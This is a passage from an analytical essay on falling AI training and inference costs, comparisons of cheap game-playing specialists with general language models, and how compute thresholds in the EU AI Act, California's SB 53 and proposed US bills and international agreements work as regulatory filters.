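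*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices and finds a much slower fall, with quality-adjusted prices roughly halving each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased their token use faster than token prices fell. The results probably differ from Roodman and Bye's largely because Roodman and Bye switch to whichever model reaches an old score most cheaply, while many real buyers move to newer models that use more tokens. Zhu's index also depends heavily on the benchmarks used to judge quality. If benchmarks that may have leaked into training data are left out, the factor by which prices fall each year changes by about 1.6 times.

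| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, DeepNash to Ataraxos | Renting hardware for the final training runs | about 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP in a language model's final training run | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model to reach a benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Running a model to reach a benchmark score | 13 times (7 to 10 for game puzzles) |
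| Zhu | Tokens from a model of a given quality | about 2 times |

The match between the two sixfold figures is a coincidence, because only the Stratego figure includes cheaper hardware. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, Stratego's rate is lower but still well within the range for language models.

The last three rows are prices for users, which give little evidence of what training costs. A company can cut its prices by accepting a smaller profit or a loss. The economist Nils Lehr raised the problem of investor subsidies in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer. The price of an answer then falls partly because the developer spent more on training.

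An exact score probably helps make an ability cheap only if developers train models on it. Mathematics and games both have exact scores, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of solving maths problems fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, while the price of solving game puzzles fell by a factor of only 7 to 10. A likely reason is that developers put a lot of effort into training models on mathematics and little into chess.

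None of these rates is likely to stay constant. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their best example comes from the fast early period. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, so the price fell more than 80-fold a year. Costs in Go followed a similar path. Most of the saving came with KataGo in 2019, and seven years later Eric Jang still needed a few thousand dollars.

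### Beating a person and beating a rival

Sokota and colleagues could stop once Ataraxos had beaten Pim Niemeijer. The best human Stratego player in ten years will probably be about as strong as he is, so each improvement in methods makes it cheaper to train an agent that can beat the best human.

"Frontier" means whatever is most capable now, so unlike the target in a game, it keeps moving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, 28 points above the original GPT-4. If a developer had spent those years only making GPT-4 cheaper, few customers would now pay frontier prices for the result.

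A frontier budget therefore depends on rivals and expected revenue as well as on the difficulty of the work. Suppose that having the best model for a year earns a company an extra $2 billion. The company then has good reason to spend $500 million on training that model, even if it could reproduce last year's best model for $50 million. Now suppose that everyone's methods become six times as efficient. The company could get the same model from a run a sixth of the size, but a rival that kept its budget would have a better one. The company therefore keeps its budget, even though the old level of ability now costs less to reach.

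Competition keeps developers spending on game agents too. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and now compete with each other. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Fourteen months of this work, between versions 16 and 17, gained about 46 Elo points, enough to score 57% against the old version. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, its open-source rival, gained more than 100 points by switching to a transformer with 191 million parameters, about 13 times as many as Ataraxos uses to choose its moves. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup. None of this work was needed to beat a person, and the agents are as narrow as ever.

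### The pioneers' bill

Cheap game agents also tended to come after more expensive ones. Libratus came before Pluribus, AlphaGo Zero before KataGo, and DeepNash before Ataraxos. The later developers knew that the goal was within reach, and they could read about methods that had worked, such as DeepNash's regularised self-play. Training Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program, cost $8,000 for a team that already had this knowledge, so we can infer little from that figure about what the knowledge cost to acquire.

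The Generals.io agent is a partial exception. Its only predecessor in its own game was a student project that cost less than $100 to train, yet it became superhuman for about $1,300 to $2,700. But Straka and colleagues took their training filter from Ataraxos, and self-play from decades of research on other games. Pioneers seem to pay once to develop a method, which is then cheap to try on the next game. This is the best evidence from games for the optimistic view, because nothing stops a good training method for language models from spreading in the same way.

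Language models that catch up with earlier ones can also be cheap to train. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the cost of matching an existing level of ability falls far faster than the usual estimates suggest. A critic in the discussion below it accepts that the cost of reaching some benchmark scores falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thinks this overstates the progress in algorithms. A later model can be trained on an earlier model's answers, and its training cost then leaves out the work that made those answers good. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way for much the same reason.

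When a developer spends little to match an ability that others already have, that shows the ability is cheap to copy. Showing that someone could have reached the frontier cheaply in the first place would require different evidence, such as a small developer that got there before the large ones without learning from their models.

### General models at chess and poker

General models are still far behind specialist agents at playing games. If they could play every game at a superhuman level, a cheap specialist would be a poor comparison for a language model, because the language model would do the specialist's job and thousands of others.

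The clearest results are for chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. They were mainly testing their own chess model, Queen, which reached a rating of 2,697, more than 450 points above Google's Gemini and more than 600 above OpenAI's Sol. Leela's neural network was stronger still, at 2,987. That is almost 900 points above Sol, which would score less than 1% against it.

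Most of Queen's chess knowledge came from a specialist network, so Queen isn't really a general model that learned chess. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a network from Leela reads the board, and a small language model uses that reading to produce a move and an explanation. Novaknown also says that the language model rates only 514 without the engine and lost all 32 games. However, the paper attributes those losses to a model called C1-4B, so the 514 may belong to a separate system. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) says that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words.

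Some of the errors are very basic. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) measures whether models keep track of the pieces, on a scale where anyone who knows the rules scores about 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.764, and the models played at novice level. This is hard to reconcile with Sol's rating, which would be respectable for a club player. The two tests may treat illegal moves differently, and they didn't cover the same models.

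In most poker tests, language models play each other. Kelly (2026) announced such a tournament for two-player hold'em in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Game Arena also ranks models at Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deception that a specialist like Pluribus couldn't play. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark, 17 frontier models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but it was only slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and cost much more per hand. Since no specialist took part, the ranking doesn't show how the models would do against Pluribus.

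For a rough estimate, suppose a language model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each decision, at $15 per million tokens. A poker hand with two decisions then costs 15 cents, and a chess game of 40 moves costs $3. At the spot price used to calculate the $144 training cost, Pluribus's search costs about a fifth of a cent per hand. The language model would cost about 80 times as much per hand and would probably play worse.

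### Models that build the specialist

A general model can write a program to play a game instead of playing it directly. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked frontier models to write poker programs, gave them five rounds to improve the code, and then had the programs play each other at six-player tables. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best programs.

By 2026, having a language model write a game-playing program had become very cheap. A tournament that July compared programs that language models had written for eight board games. Fable 5 came first in one category at an average of $1.58 per program, and GPT-5.6 Sol came a close second at about $10. The tournament ranked the programs only against each other, so they may be far from superhuman. Jang's AutoGo, also built with AI coding tools, is a much stronger program for its game, but Jang directed the work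 himself and paid for the training.

These prices cover only the last step. A model can write a board-game program for $1.58 because its developer has already paid to train it on a huge amount of code and text. A general model can help produce a narrow agent for a few dollars or a few thousand, but Ataraxos does not help build a general model.

### How many specialists for the price of one general model?

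The table divides the cost of three language-model training runs by the cost of three game agents.

| | Grok 4 ($490 million) | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP ($160 million) | DeepSeek-V3 ($5.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus ($144) | 3.4 million | 1.1 million | 39,000 |
| Ataraxos ($8,000) | 61,000 | 20,000 | 700 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run (about $1 million) | 490 | 160 | 6 |

Training 20,000 specialists at Ataraxos's $8,000 each would cost as much as one frontier run, but that doesn't mean a developer could cover most useful work for that price. Each specialist also needs a programmer, a test and a simulator, and for most jobs a good simulator can't currently be bought at any price. If testing each specialist cost the $56,000 that Facebook paid for Pluribus's matches, the same budget would cover only 2,500 specialists, before salaries.

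The sum also treats general ability as a long list of separate tasks, but real work mixes them. Handling an insurance claim may require reading a medical report, checking a contract and writing a tactful letter. With 1,000 basic skills there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a separate agent for each pair would cost about $4 billion even at Ataraxos's price. A general model can often combine two skills that nobody trained it to use together. On the other hand, the sum undervalues the specialists at their own games, since Sol can't replace Leela.

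A better comparison asks how many tasks a buyer needs:

break-even number of tasks = general model's training cost ÷ (cost of building one specialist − cost of adapting the general model to one task)

Suppose a specialist costs $250,000 to build, including its simulator and tests, and adapting a general model to the same task costs $50,000. A company that trained its own general model for $160 million would need to use it for 800 tasks to break even. Hardly any companies train their own, however. If 1,000 companies share the cost through the prices they pay, each one's share is $160,000, less than the $200,000 it saves on a single task. Frontier developers can afford such large budgets partly because many customers share the cost.

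For a single task done many times, running costs can make a specialist cheaper than a general model. On the assumptions above, a poker site that wanted to compare 100 million hands a year with expert play would pay about $190,000 for Pluribus's search, or $15 million for the language model's reasoning. The site would do better to build the specialist, however small its share of the general model's training cost.

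## What can forecasters and regulators infer from a compute budget?

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which charted the compute used in the largest AI training runs since 2012. They found that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. The chart ran from AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero.

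Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5 times a year, and the largest training runs soon fell far behind that pace. When GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, the trend implied a run more than 500 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the trend implied a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times more than GPT-4 used. A run of that size would cost about $300 billion at $2 per H100-hour.

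Cost was one objection at the time. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, written for AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey calculated that the price of the largest training runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the compute trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, but it ended in less than 3.5.

The chart also combined systems that used computing in different ways. AlexNet learned from a fixed set of labelled photographs, while AlphaGo Zero used over 99% of its computing to play the games it learned from. If we count only the learning, its three-day run took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is ten times as much as the first transformer instead of 4,000 times. Self-play is part of training, so it belongs in the total. But the total depends heavily on how much search the developer does for each training example, and KataGo later reached the same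 level with much less computing.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) identifies three trends in the training compute of 123 systems. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months. After that, it doubled about every six months for most systems. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies also began training systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and the compute for these larger runs doubled about every ten months.

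OpenAI's trend line started with ordinary systems and ended with very large ones, so the jump in compute between the two groups looked like faster growth. Doubling every six months for five years multiplies compute by about 1,000, and a one-off 100-fold jump raises that to 100,000, not far from OpenAI's figure. Forecasters can't extrapolate a jump like that. However, the researchers split the runs by size rather than by task, so their series of larger runs still mixes game agents with language models.

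### What compute predicts well, and what it doesn't

Compute is most informative when one team keeps its methods fixed and changes only the size of its runs. Jones's Hex programs improved so regularly that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Meta could choose the size of Llama 3.1 from experiments on much smaller models. Kaplan likewise describes pre-training loss as a good tool for forecasting a model's strength at the end of pre-training.

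Small experiments can still give misleading results if methods work differently at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which the mixture-of-experts design makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A developer who tested such a design only on small runs might discard it.

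Forecasters and regulators can't infer what a system can do from its training compute alone, because the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities on different tasks. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and GPT-3's training used almost the same number of operations. AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world but could do nothing else, while GPT-3 could write passable text on most subjects but was not the best at any of them.

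Compute is also a poor basis for comparing the capabilities of systems from different years, because methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored GPT-4 with at most a fifth of its compute. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times as much compute adds roughly as much capability as 16 months of improvements in algorithms and data. According to a guess in *My picture of the present in AI*, algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. If so, a forecaster who tracks only compute leaves out the main source of progress.

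Progress also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the pace of improvement nearly doubled on its own index and rose 40% that October on a benchmark from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A line fitted to earlier models' compute and scores would have given forecasters no reason to expect them.

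Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that letting an agent use more compute during a test changes its measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to move.

### Where the legal lines lie

Lawmakers use training compute mostly to decide which models need a closer look. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

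The main American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the order inspired the high thresholds in later US bills. One of those bills became California's SB 53 in 2025, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

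Every game agent in the table is below both lines. The Pluribus figure is a generous upper limit that assumes 100 billion operations per second on each core.

| Game agent | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line ÷ this amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | under 5 × 10¹⁸ | over 2 million |
| Ataraxos | about 10²¹ | about 10,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 2.8 × 10²² | about 360 |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | about 150 |
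| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.4 × 10²³ | about 30 |
| DeepNash, if each node was one chip | up to 10²⁴ | at least 10 |

The figures in the last column would be ten times larger for California's threshold. DeepNash could be closer than the table suggests, because the upper limit on its compute would be higher if each node had several chips. A game agent trained inefficiently enough could therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither law would cover it, because both apply only to general models.

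*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why lawmakers single out general models. Many of these models' abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for harm. More capable models are also likely to have more users who rely on them more heavily, so their failures matter more. By contrast, extra compute mostly helps a game agent win more often. But narrow systems can be harmful too, and Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

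### The case for a first filter

A regulator who wants early warning of a dangerous model needs something that can be measured before the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available. A developer can estimate it from its plans, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. For a given method, a developer can't easily reduce compute without making the model weaker. Training costs also rise with compute, so rules based on compute keep the burden off developers with little money.

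Tests of dangerous capabilities and counts of users are closer to what regulators care about than compute is, but they come too late. The tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to trigger notification and testing, with the test results determining which safety measures the developer must take. They accept some precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think this criticism overlooks the limited role they give to thresholds. Their reply is reasonable for harmless models above the threshold, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and testing.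 It doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the regulator may never hear about.

Better algorithms make this second problem worse every year. Suppose an ability took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, reaching the same ability in December 2026 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls fourfold a year, the figure would be 1.4 × 10²⁴. Both are well below even the European threshold.

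Heim and Koessler foresaw that better algorithms would be a reason to lower compute thresholds, but they also gave reasons to raise them. If models just above a threshold turn out to be safe, monitoring them wastes effort. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also captures smaller developers, who can less easily afford to comply. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on whether the regulator wants to track a fixed level of danger or the most capable current models.

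### Which operations count?

When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% in the language-model cases they knew of. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because developers may fine-tune the same model many times. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

Counting only pre-training compute now misses more than it used to. Epoch AI points out that pre-training once made up 90% to 99% of the total, but developers now also rely on reasoning training, synthetic data, reward models and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Biden's order counted both pre-training and post-training, which could still leave out a lot of compute.

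A company could train a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never release it, and then use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a smaller model on the large model's answers. Counted alone, the smaller model's training is half the Californian threshold, although its abilities depend on a total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators could count the larger model's training too, but a company could then have to meet the full set of duties for every small model it distils.

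### How many models will cross the lines?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run, based on investment, hardware prices and the length of training runs. It then estimates how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that the compute used to train other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010.

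| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These totals cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable, and a model retrained from another doesn't count separately, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one. A regulator who counted every released variant would have more models to oversee.

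Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. For a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of its compute, their median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year, with little growth.

A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, low enough to include the Opus 4 models if Nesov's estimate of 7.5 × 10²⁵ is right. But it would rise with the next record run, and models of the same size as Opus 4 could then fall below it without having become any safer.

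Epoch AI's median forecast is that 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. That looks high given Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast could still be right, because other developers may have larger runs they haven't described.

### Should the line move to 10²⁵?

Sam McCandlish, who made that disclosure, concludes from it that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He adds that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation.

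Anthropic called SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported the bill. McCandlish says that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors, although outsiders can't check the efficiency claim while the other companies keep their figures secret.

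The lower threshold also appears in a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it has promoted since June. Independent evaluators would test developers and their frontier models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Compute would thus help determine which models get tested, while any decision to block one would depend on the danger it posed, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

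The investor David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argues that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. There is some support for his view, since a well-funded startup can already afford the $12 million to $17 million that 10²⁵ FLOP costs at recent contract prices. If hardware keeps improving at the rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, the price will fall by a factor of five in five years.

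A second condition, based on company size, could deal with much of this. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But such a condition also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. The legislature conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation.

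Lowering the threshold would also be a temporary fix. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 15 months of progress. If it falls twentyfold a year, the highest estimate for any single Llama generation, the same cut would offset about nine months.

### Can governments verify an agreement by counting chips?

Some proposals for international agreements depend much more on compute than these laws do. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, replied that secret projects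 now look easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy roughly 9,100 H100s for a year. Those chips would draw a little under 10 megawatts and have about 3% of Colossus 1's computing power. After one more year of sixfold progress in algorithms, about 1,500 H100s could produce the same result in a year.

A secret project would need far more chips if it also had to develop the methods. If its final run used the same share of research computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, it would need 40,000 to 95,000 chips instead of 9,100, and these would be much harder to hide. Publishing the algorithms, as Plan A requires, would spare a secret project most of that work. Withholding them would increase the computing needed to cheat, but governments would then know less about how much computing a dangerous model needs.

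Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure may change less than it seems to, since the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The important quantity for an agreement is the compute that dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If he is right, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. This would give a verified agreement more time, but each further improvement in efficiency would lower the requirement again, so how much time depends on whether progress in algorithms slows once the agreement is in force.

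### Measuring something other than one run

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to go beyond an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have missed most of the improvement in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025.

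In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose looking at a company's whole computing budget. Companies would regularly disclose how much computing goes to serving customers, improving capabilities, safety research and other purposes, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Limiting the share used for capabilities research would slow progress even if no single run were large. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on that share from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think this is most likely too little on its own. The auditor would also have to judge what counts as capabilities research, which is harder than counting operations.

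California may also move away from relying on a single threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during and after training. The state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.
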